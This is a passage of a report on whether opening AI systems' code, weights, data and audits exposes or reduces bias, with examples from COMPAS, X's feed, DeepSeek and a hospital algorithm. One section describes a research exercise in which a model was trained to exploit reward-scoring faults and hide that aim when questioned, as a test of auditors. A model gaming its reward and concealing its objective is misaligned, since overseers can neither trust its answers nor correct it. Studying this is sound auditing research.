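# Does openness reduce bias and manipulation in deployed AI systems?

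## What does openness mean for an AI system, and how could it reduce bias?

Employers use AI systems to sort job applicants, police forces and welfare offices use them to decide whom to investigate, and social media companies use them to order what people read. Many people now also ask chatbots questions. Any of these systems can treat one group worse than another or steer its users, and outsiders often can't tell. A common remedy is openness, also called transparency, which means giving people outside the company access to a system's code, data, instructions, test results or audits. *State of the Evidence* (Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido, 2023), a review of research on algorithmic transparency, cites a survey of 84 sets of AI principles and guidelines in which transparency appeared more often than any other principle.

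In this report, the vendor is the organisation that builds or sells an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation, such as an employer or a police force, that uses it on people. A company that runs its own chatbot is both.

### Bias and manipulation

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in a system's errors or outcomes between groups, or a systematic slant in what it writes or shows, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that speech recognition consistently performs worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The resulting errors are a nuisance on a phone, but in a courtroom transcript they can put the wrong words into the official record.

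Manipulation means steering people's choices or beliefs in ways they do not notice or were not told about. A shopping assistant that lists the sellers paying the highest commission first manipulates buyers if the list is headed "best for you", but the same list headed "sorted by commission" would be an ordinary advertisement. Disclosure therefore affects manipulation more directly than bias, because an applicant rejected by a biased system is no better off for knowing how it works unless someone then changes the system or the decision.

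Some technical papers use "manipulation" in a different sense. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) use it to mean a developer faking the answers an auditor receives, which is more clearly called "deceiving the audit."

### Measuring a difference between groups

Many tests for bias start from the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. Suppose a hiring system sends 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants on to an interview. The demographic parity difference is the gap between the two rates:

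|0.30 − 0.20| = 0.10

The impact ratio is one group's rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group:

0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67

These two figures can give different impressions of the same system. Rates of 90% and 80% also differ by 0.10, but their ratio is 0.89. Rates of 3% and 2% differ by only 0.01, and their ratio is again 0.67. A vendor that can choose between the figures can publish the one that makes its system look less biased.

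US regulators have used the ratio since 1978. Under the four-fifths guideline, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, 2024). The hiring system above, at 67%, is below that threshold. The guideline is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. With ten applicants in each group, selection rates of 30% and 20% mean three people selected against two. With a thousand in each group, they mean 300 against 200, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

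The guideline's legal standing has weakened. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the US executive branch, concluded that the guidelines containing it adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute on job discrimination. The Justice Department said they had pressured employers to discriminate by race, since an employer could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever its likely intent. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explained that the opinion does not amend the statute or end claims by private parties or under state law. The EEOC has also moved to rescind its guidelines. According to National Law Review, its agenda projected a final action in November 2026, effective in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the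 proposal had gone to the White House for review. Impact ratios can still be calculated without the guideline, and New York City's audit law makes employers publish them.

For systems that flag people for suspicion, the false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent people who are flagged, is often more informative than the selection rate. Suppose a fraud detector flags 100 of 1,000 benefit claimants in each of two groups. The selection rates are identical, so the parity difference is zero and the impact ratio is 1. But if each group contains 900 honest claimants, and the detector flags 18 of them in one group and 63 in the other, the false-positive rates are 2% and 7%. An honest person in the second group then runs three and a half times the risk of a wrongful investigation.

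What an outsider can measure thus depends on what the vendor or deployer makes available. Calculating selection rates requires the system's decisions and each person's group. Calculating a false-positive rate also requires knowing who was actually honest, which the deployer may know but sometimes nobody does. Defining the groups also involves a choice. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) points out that "race" in an audit can mean how people identify themselves, their skin tone, or how a hired labeller classified them, and these do not always match.

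### What can be opened, and to whom

Openness covers several quite different things.

| What is opened | What it is | What an outsider could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The program that trains the model or turns its output into a decision | Which inputs and fixed rules the system uses |
| Model weights | The numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour | How the model responds to any test the outsider cares to run |
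| Training data | The examples from which the model learned | Which groups are scarce, and which past decisions the model imitates |
| Decision records | Logs of real cases and their results | Selection rates, and sometimes error rates, in actual use |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that a vendor gives a chatbot before the user's message | Whether the vendor asked for a slant |
| Test results | The vendor's own measurements | What the vendor knew, and when |
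| Audit reports | Findings from a structured test against a stated standard | Whether the system met that standard |

Who receives the information matters as much as what is disclosed. A vendor can publish to everyone, report to a regulator, give vetted researchers confidential access, or explain a decision to the person it affected. A rejected applicant wants to know why and can do little with the model's weights, but one person's explanation is of little use to a regulator looking for a pattern across thousands of applicants.

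Scholars of transparency have mostly moved away from the idea that more disclosure is always better. In their review, Valderrama and colleagues describe the work of Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent open-records requests to US governments and came to favour "meaningful transparency", meaning enough knowledge to approve or disapprove of an algorithm's performance. Publishing the source code does not necessarily provide that knowledge. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, also cited in the review, asks that people be able to understand an explanation of the results and that independent experts have access to the code and data, which does not require releasing either to the public.

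### How far inside an auditor can look

When a system stays on the vendor's servers, much depends on how deeply outsiders can access it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms for levels of access and adds a new one.

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, as any chatbot user can. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible next words or some of its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. White-box access lets the auditor inspect and run the model itself, including its weights, and train it further to see whether dormant behaviour appears. A vendor worried about theft can offer a close substitute by letting auditors run any analysis they like through an interface without giving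 them a copy of the weights.

Casper and colleagues introduced the term "outside-the-box access" for access to the material around a model: source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the vendor's internal test results. It is independent of white-box access, since an auditor can have every weight without being able to examine the training data, or have all of this material without ever having run the model.

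Their example of political pandering shows the benefit of deeper access. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot adjusts its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can pose as a conservative, then as a liberal, and compare the replies. A difference would be evidence of bias, but even many matching replies cannot rule out a difference on the next question. With white-box access, the auditor can train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably has no usable information about the user's politics. That failure is better evidence that the bias is absent than any number of matching replies, although a better classifier might succeed.

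In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue for black-box audits. They say these audits provide evidence of what the system does, so it is clear where to attribute a result. The same test works on systems of any internal design, costs less than the alternatives, and lets the vendor keep its trade secrets. They treat black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have, but acknowledge that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. Their position is therefore closer to that of Casper and colleagues than the debate over access levels would suggest.

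Goyal and colleagues tested how an auditor's access to a model affects what it can detect. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, with demographic parity differences of varying size, and used a second neural network as the auditor to estimate each difference. They varied the auditor's access to the classifier, the number of queries it received (from 4 to 100) and its computing capacity. More queries and more computing capacity improved the estimates more than deeper access did. This makes sense because a parity difference is a property of a system's outputs, and collecting more outputs gives a better estimate of it. But access to the internals was decisive when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's response to a different input. The classifiers had only five input features each, so the experiment helps explain the logic of auditing but doesn't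 predict the results of auditing a commercial hiring product.

### Who carries out the audit

Audits for discrimination are older than AI. Geiger and colleagues trace them to the American civil rights era, when testers sent actors of different races but similar incomes and backgrounds to ask about the same kinds of housing. On average, landlords rejected Black applicants more often and quoted them higher rents. Researchers who test closed AI systems from outside often cite this work as their model because the testers didn't need to know how landlords made their decisions.

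An audit is a structured test of a system against a stated standard, and audits are usually classified by the auditor's tie to the developer. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) defines a first-party audit as one carried out by the developer itself, a second-party audit as one by a contractor, such as one of the big accounting firms, and a third-party audit as one by an organisation with no contractual relationship to the developer. Terms vary between papers. Cen and Alur call a hired firm an "external" auditor, while other writers use "external" for any outsider.

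Auditors with more access tend to be less independent. According to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), first-party auditors have privileged access to internal documents and data but doubtful independence, while third-party auditors may have only public data to work with. A hired firm falls between the two. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) lists regulators, academics, civil society groups, investigative journalists and specialised law firms among those already doing third-party audits, and warns that conflicts of interest can compromise their audits too.

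### From disclosure to repair

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale gave the case for openness its best-known statement in *The Black Box Society* (2015). Companies that score and rank people in secret escape accountability, on his account, because nobody outside can tell whether they have done wrong. Openness is then a precondition: no one can contest a bias that no one can see. For openness to reduce bias as well as expose it, however, a whole series of events has to take place:

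1. The vendor or deployer discloses something about the system, or someone else gets it out.
2. Someone able to examine the disclosure does so.
3. The examination shows a bias.
4. Somebody with power over the vendor, such as a customer, a regulator or a court, reacts.
5. The vendor repairs the system.
6. Someone checks that the repair worked.

Each link can fail, and the following sections test them in turn. The number of links is also a reason for modest expectations. If each of the six links held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

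Openness can also reduce bias before any inspection takes place, because a vendor that expects one may fix its system beforehand. Casper and colleagues count this deterrence among the benefits of access. Raman and colleagues likewise argue that a duty to disclose the make-up of a dataset forces a company to confront problems it might otherwise have missed. But a vendor has little to fear from an inspection that nobody will act on, and Raman and colleagues cite "a handful of examples" of companies changing their practices to avoid bad publicity, regulators or lawsuits.

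The best-known objection comes from Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, whose article *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) distinguishes between seeing a system, understanding it, and being able to govern it. A disclosure can reach people who have no power to act on it, or bury the important fact under many unimportant ones. Geiger and colleagues, who cite the article, call transparency "a resource, not a guarantee" of accountability, and they use the example of a coin to show how narrow an inspection can be. Statisticians find it hard to make a coin that is biased in itself. The bias usually comes from how the coin is tossed, so an audit of the coin would find nothing wrong. Similarly, a model that passes every test can still do harm if the officials using it override its scores for some people and follow them for others.

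Valderrama and colleagues take from Jenna Burrell a distinction between three reasons a system can be opaque: its owner keeps it secret, most people cannot read code, or the model is too complex for anyone to follow. Disclosure removes the secrecy, and training or hired experts can help with the code, but none of these makes a very complex model intelligible.

Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that source code alone may reveal little about how a program will behave, especially when its behaviour depends on data it has learned from. Outsiders also cannot be sure that the published version is the one that made a given decision. The paper's proposed alternative uses cryptography. An organisation commits in advance to a sealed copy of its decision rule, then proves mathematically that it applied that rule in each case, without revealing the rule. This guards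 against favouritism and after-the-fact changes, but a biased rule applied consistently to everyone would pass the check unless the organisation also had to prove something about the rule's fairness.

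## Does publishing code or model weights reveal bias?

Kroll and colleagues' warning about source code applies most strongly to systems that learn from data. The code of such a system sets out how it learns, while the weights decide what happens to a particular applicant or post. Suppose a hiring model scores each applicant as

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a fact from the CV, and training picks the w's that best reproduce an employer's past decisions. The published program would contain this formula and the method for fitting it. If the employer's managers used to mark people down for career gaps, the weight on gaps comes out negative, and mothers tend to score lower. With another employer's records, the same program might set that weight near zero. Someone reading the code could not tell the two systems apart.

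Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that models trained on the same data with different algorithms will usually behave much more alike than models trained on different data with the same algorithm.

### A flaw that reading the code exposed

When programmers write the decision rules themselves, a careful reader of the code can find a bad one. New York City's medical examiner built the Forensic Statistical Tool to analyse DNA mixtures, which contain DNA from several people. At each tested location on the genome, the program divided the probability of the evidence if the suspect contributed to the sample by its probability if an unrelated stranger did. It then multiplied these likelihood ratios together. A result well above 1 counts against the suspect.

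For more than five years, defence lawyers failed to get an expert's review of the program. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2019) criticises courts for too often denying defendants the source code of software that produces the evidence against them. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the laboratory to show its code to Nathaniel Adams, an expert for the defendant Kevin Johnson. Adams found a function that could drop a location from the calculation, which the laboratory had left out of its account of its method.

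Dropping a location can change the result because the ratios from each location are multiplied together. If three locations give ratios of 10, 5 and 0.02, the product is 1 and the evidence is neutral. Without the third location, which points strongly away from the suspect, the product is 50.

Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right to Confront Your Accusers*, measured the function's effect on the laboratory's own validation samples. It took effect in 104 of 439 samples (23.7%) and skewed results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample, a bias against innocent suspects of any group. Reading the code was enough to find the function, but the researchers had to run the program with and without it to learn which way it skewed the results.

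In 2017, at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, Caproni lifted the order that had kept the code confidential, and ProPublica published the code. By then the laboratory had used the tool in over 1,300 criminal cases and had switched to a commercial program for new ones. In 2020 New York's highest court ruled in *People v. Williams* that a trial judge should have held a hearing on the tool's scientific acceptance before admitting its results, but it found the error harmless and upheld the conviction. Opening the code exposed the flaw and helped discredit the tool, but it did not automatically reopen old cases.

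### X's code releases

The social network X, formerly Twitter, is the main test of publishing the code of a machine-learning system. Its "For you" feed predicts how each user will react to each post and ranks posts accordingly. Twitter published much of the feed's code on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company.

Readers of Twitter's published code quickly found labels marking whether a post's author was Musk, a Democrat, a Republican or a "power user". According to Robison (2023), in *Elon Musk's open-source Twitter code is 'completely dishonest'*, comments in the code said the labels were only for collecting metrics, so that product changes would not hurt one group more than another. Musk said he had not known about the labels and that dividing people by party made no sense. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, noted that the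 metrics went to the system Twitter used to evaluate new features. They could therefore have influenced which features Twitter launched, even if they never directly changed a post's rank. Twitter soon deleted the metrics code.

Some later commentary overstates this evidence. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann says the early code directly revealed preferences for Musk's posts. The labels prove only that Twitter counted those posts separately, which a company might do either to boost an account or to check that other accounts aren't harmed.

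The clearest finding in the code Twitter published in 2023 was a hand-written rule that multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the audience, because a post's reach also depends on how users respond to it and how the system reacts to those responses. Only Twitter could know the real increase, if it had tested for it. The release lacked the trained models and the data behind them. Messing added that Twitter had just raised the price of bulk data access to $500,000 a year, so most researchers could not afford the alternative of studying the feed from outside.

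X published a large code update in 2025. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) started from the finished feed and traced each decision back as far as the roughly 615,000 lines of code allowed. It found 13 places where the running system depends on something that X had left out. For example, the code includes the formula that combines predicted likes, replies and other reactions, but all 30 of its ranking weights default to zero, and X sets the real values elsewhere. X also uses its language model, Grok, to label posts as spam or low quality, and the published code doesn't include Grok's criteria.

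The audit also shows how a preference can become harder for outsiders to see. By 2025 the explicit boosts for subscribers had been removed or were in code that no longer ran. Subscriber status had instead become an input to the ranking model, which might use it to raise or lower a post's score, or might ignore it. An auditor could read the old multiplier in the code, but would have to run the model on pairs of posts that differ only in the author's subscriber status to measure the new effect.

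Old code can also mislead. Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 references to missing parameters in code that X's 2025 feed never ran, and a less careful reader would have reported that X still used the mechanisms in that code. Few researchers have practice at inspecting source code. Of the 176 algorithm audits in a review that Bekavac and Mayer cite, only one had done so.

### The 2026 releases

PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that on 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish a new version of X's algorithm within a week, and to repeat this every four weeks with detailed notes. The code, published on 20 January, was for a ranking system built on the same design as Grok. It did not include the weighting of different reactions, the training data or the trained model.

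In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code X released a "redacted" version of its algorithm. He objected that such a release gives the impression that outsiders could audit the system when they can't. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social networks, said he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed. The release also disclosed less than the 2023 one about how much the algorithm values likes relative to replies, and X cited security as the reason.

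The updates did not keep to the promised four-week schedule, which would have produced seven by mid-August. The two that drew notice came on 15 May and 13 August. Musk announced the first in a post quoted in Glitchwire's *X open sources its algorithm again* (2026).

The August release was much fuller. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, it made the public code 10 to 15 times larger and added the filters and ranking parameters. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the values, some of which are:

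| Predicted reaction | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Sharing by copied link | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Many users concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers corrected them the next day. The system multiplies each coefficient by the probability that this particular viewer will react in that way, and then adds up the results:

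score = Σ (coefficient × predicted probability)

Reports are over a thousand times rarer than likes. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.004% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.025 to the post's score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.009.

These figures show what X rewards, which the 2025 code did not. They don't show whom the feed favours, because that also depends on the probabilities, which come from a learned model called Phoenix. If Phoenix has learned that angry posts attract replies, angry posts will rank higher, even though no coefficient is assigned to anger. X published the code for training Phoenix, along with synthetic data and smaller configurations for experiments, but a model trained on that data would not learn the habits of real users.

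Outsiders also have to trust that the public code is the code in use. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that Musk promised in July to release everything "with no exceptions" and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that it matched the live system. Pensler mentions in *Auf GitHub* that unnamed researchers saw the August code before its release, but an early look at the code is not the promised comparison with the live system.

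### Measuring what the feed does

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) measured effects that no release had disclosed. Working without X's help, the economists recruited active American users in the summer of 2023, a few months after the first code release. They randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

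Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction. An index of all the questions on policy and current events shifted by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. Among those who switched, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed, and 40.9% did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33.4%. Party identification and hostility towards the other party did not change.

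The researchers also collected the posts that several hundred participants saw under each setting. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts about 3% more likely. Posts from news organisations were 58% less likely to appear.

Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because new users of the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists, and people who follow such accounts continue to see their posts in a chronological feed. But the two groups had chosen their original settings themselves and may have differed in ways the survey did not measure. The main results also come from only about 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed, and they apply to the 2023 algorithm, which X has since replaced.

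Nobody could have worked out these effects from the code alone, since they depend on the trained model, on what people post and on whom they choose to follow. But the experiment cannot explain why the feed leaned to the right. Musk's preferences are one possible explanation, but earlier research cited in the paper found a similar tilt in 2016, under different owners, so a system built only to maximize engagement might produce it too. The code is useful for forming hypotheses about the cause. For example, if conservative activists were more likely to pay for a subscription, the multiplier for subscribers could account for part of the tilt. X could test this by switching the multiplier off for a random set of users.

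### When outsiders can run the model

Twitter had tried a more useful kind of openness two years earlier with a much smaller system, the model it had used since 2018 to crop photographs in its timeline. The model worked by predicting where people would look first. In 2020 users posted pictures containing both a white face and a Black face, and complained that the crops kept showing the white face.

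*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), a study by Twitter's researchers, reported that Twitter's cropping model departed from demographic parity by 8% in favour of women over men and by 4% in favour of white over Black people. In May 2021 Twitter published the results with code that let others run the model, and began showing ordinary photographs uncropped in its mobile apps. That summer it offered cash prizes to anyone who could find further harms.

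The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated artificial faces and altered them step by step to see which changes raised the model's scores. The scores rose as faces became slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Another entry found that the model favoured Latin over Arabic script. Kulynych's method needs thousands of trials on a working model, so he could not have used it with the code alone.

Users' complaints and an internal study led Twitter to withdraw the crop before the bounty began, so the bounty cannot be credited with that decision. It did reveal biases that the company had not looked for, but in a feature that Twitter was already giving up and could easily do without. Under Musk, Twitter later dismissed the team that ran the bounty.

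### Political censorship in DeepSeek's models

Publishing a large language model's weights allows the same sort of testing on a system that millions of people use. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Within days, Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools, asked the model 1,360 questions on topics sensitive to the Chinese government, and it refused to answer about 85% of them.

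Having DeepSeek's weights helped testers work out where its censorship came from. *Wired* (2025) compared DeepSeek's own app with copies of the model running elsewhere. The app sometimes began an answer and then deleted it, which pointed to a filter on DeepSeek's service. The other copies had no such filter but still avoided some subjects or repeated official positions, so part of the slant had to be in the weights. Someone with access only to the app would have seen the two effects mixed together.

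Anyone with the weights can also try to remove the bias. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the model that it had trained further. Its experts identified about 300 censored topics, and the company used these to build a set of 40,000 prompts in several languages. Perplexity reported that the new model answered sensitive questions and still reasoned as well as the original.

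Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of the repaired model. They wrote the opening words of a model's reply, let the model continue by naming topics it would avoid, and used each answer to search for more. On a model whose safety training data was public, the method found 31 of 36 forbidden topics within 1,000 prompts. Perplexity's repair worked at full precision, but refusals in line with the Chinese government's positions came back after the researchers quantised the model, storing its weights less precisely so that it would run on cheaper hardware.

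So the retraining had suppressed the censorship without fully erasing it, and testing one copy of a model does not show how a compressed copy will behave. DeepSeek was not involved in the retraining, so people who used its app got the original behaviour unless DeepSeek chose to change it.

### Searching for a bias nobody has named

Testers of DeepSeek knew which subjects to ask about, but a slant that no one suspects is harder to find. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, staged to see how well auditors would do. The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, even where the scoring was faulty. They gave the model documents describing 52 supposed faults in the scoring, such as giving higher scores to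 recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit many of them. The model learned to pursue the general aim of getting high scores and to conceal that aim when asked about it.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing what the trainers had done. The three teams with the weights and training data uncovered the objective, but the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

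This only appears to contradict the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, in which extra queries improved an auditor's estimate more than deeper access did. Their auditor already knew what to measure, a gap between two groups, whereas Anthropic's teams first had to discover what to measure.

Four teams are too few for a firm conclusion about access. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell how much either would have helped alone. The training documents described the scoring faults in plain language, so anyone searching the data could find clues to them. An ordinary hiring model that learned its bias from thousands of managers' decisions would have no document explaining the bias.

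### Open-washing

Vendors often call a model "open source" when they have published only its weights, a practice that critics call open-washing. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, extended that definition to AI in October 2024. To qualify, a developer must provide the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but need not provide the data itself.

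*Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) compared more than 45 systems on 14 aspects of openness, including data, documentation and licensing. Many of the systems described as open were "open weight" at best, and their developers withheld information about training and fine-tuning data. The "open" label has legal value in the EU, where the AI Act exempts some open-source models from documentation duties.

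The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores large developers each year on how much they disclose, whether or not they release model weights. In the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues found that disclosure had worsened, with the average score falling to 40 out of 100 from 58 a year earlier. Some of the fall may reflect new questions and newly included companies. Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

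A few developers publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, releases the weights, code and training data for its OLMo models. A researcher who finds a slant in OLMo can search the training data for texts that might have caused it. Researchers could measure the refusals in DeepSeek's R1 and partly train them away, but without the training data they could not trace which examples had produced the refusals.

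## What can opened data show about bias?

Decision records, which pair a system's scores with what later happened to people, let an outsider compare groups. Training data may help explain a difference, but it cannot show how the finished system treats anyone.

### The COMPAS dispute

Courts in several US states use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its vendor, Northpointe (now equivant), calculates the scores from answers to 137 questions about the defendant. In 2016 the vendor told ProPublica which kinds of factors the formula included, such as education and employment, but kept the calculations secret.

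The scores were easier to get because Florida has strong open-records laws. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters obtained two years of scores from the Broward County sheriff and matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a medium or high score as a flag, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They could then compare scores with later arrests for 7,214 defendants of all races.

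| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Share not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The vendor, equivant, "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It based its case on the last row, which shows that a flag meant about the same risk of reoffending for defendants of either race.

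Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these rates are tied together by a formula:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

- FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of people flagged among those who do not reoffend.
- p is the base rate, the share of the whole group who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend.
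- TPR is the true-positive rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score flags.

Suppose a score is used on two groups of 1,000 people, and 50% of the first group reoffend but only 30% of the second. In both groups, the score flags 60% of the people who reoffend (TPR), and 60% of the people it flags reoffend (PPV). In the first group, it flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders. Since they make up only 60% of the people flagged, it must also flag 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false-positive rate of 40%. In the second group, it flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 120 of the 700 others, a false-positive rate of 17%.

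A vendor could raise the second group's false-positive rate to 40% as well, but the score would then flag 180 reoffenders and 280 others in that group. Only 39% of the people flagged there would reoffend, compared with 60% in the first group. When two groups reoffend at different rates, they can match on all of these measures only if the score flags nobody wrongly.

The choice between the measures depends partly on whose point of view one takes. A judge wants a flag to mean the same thing for every defendant. ProPublica argued that the tool looks very different to defendants, especially those it wrongly marks as future criminals. The records established the disparity, but more records of the same kind would not settle which measure to use.

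The base rates are also questionable because they measure arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a score could satisfy the vendor's measure and still reproduce that bias.

ProPublica published its dataset, so others could check its work. The vendor found overlapping time periods in the records of four defendants out of 10,985. ProPublica acknowledged the error but said it did not change the results. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a larger error. ProPublica had dropped people it could not follow for two years, but only if they had not reoffended. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the data and raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and predictive values in the table are therefore too high. The false-positive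 rates are unaffected, because their calculation uses only people who did not reoffend.

### Finding the cause of a bias in health care

ProPublica had COMPAS's scores and the outcomes, but not the formula. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had much more data for their 2019 paper, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Through a large academic hospital, they obtained a commercial algorithm's inputs and scores, the quantity it had learned to predict, and the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

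The hospital used the score to choose patients for a programme that gave them extra help from nurses and more appointments. The hospital automatically selected anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get in. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

The algorithm was biased because its developers had it predict patients' future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how much care they needed. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that Black patients cost less because poverty makes care harder to reach, and because discrimination and distrust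 affect how Black patients and doctors deal with each other.

To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure depends on how ill patients turned out to be, which no hospital knows in advance. In a more realistic test, they trained new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted total costs, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

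As with COMPAS, the system was fair by one measure and unfair by another. But the programme was meant for patients with complex health needs, which is a good reason to judge the score by health rather than cost.

The vendor was Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the company replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". New York's health and financial regulators told Optum to either show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it. In their letter, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, they called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not".

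The company had been more cooperative in private. When the researchers contacted it, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. The company and the researchers then built a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. This showed that the bias could be repaired, but it didn't establish whether the company had repaired the product hospitals were using.

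### Half a million job-matching records

Auditors of Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, had plenty of records but could not identify the cause of the disparities from them. The agency searches for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue. Its staff turn an employer's vacancy into filters and keywords, review the returned profiles, and send the employer a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analyses about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between 2017 and 2022.

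Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Larger gaps appeared when the audit divided the shortlisting records into smaller groups.

| Group of records | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs paying €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
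| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

For jobs paying under €15,000, women and men were almost equally likely to be shortlisted. The gender gap also shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates for everyone roughly halved over the same years, which would have cut the gap to about 3.2 points even if the ratio of women's to men's rates had stayed the same. The records do not show what narrowed it further.

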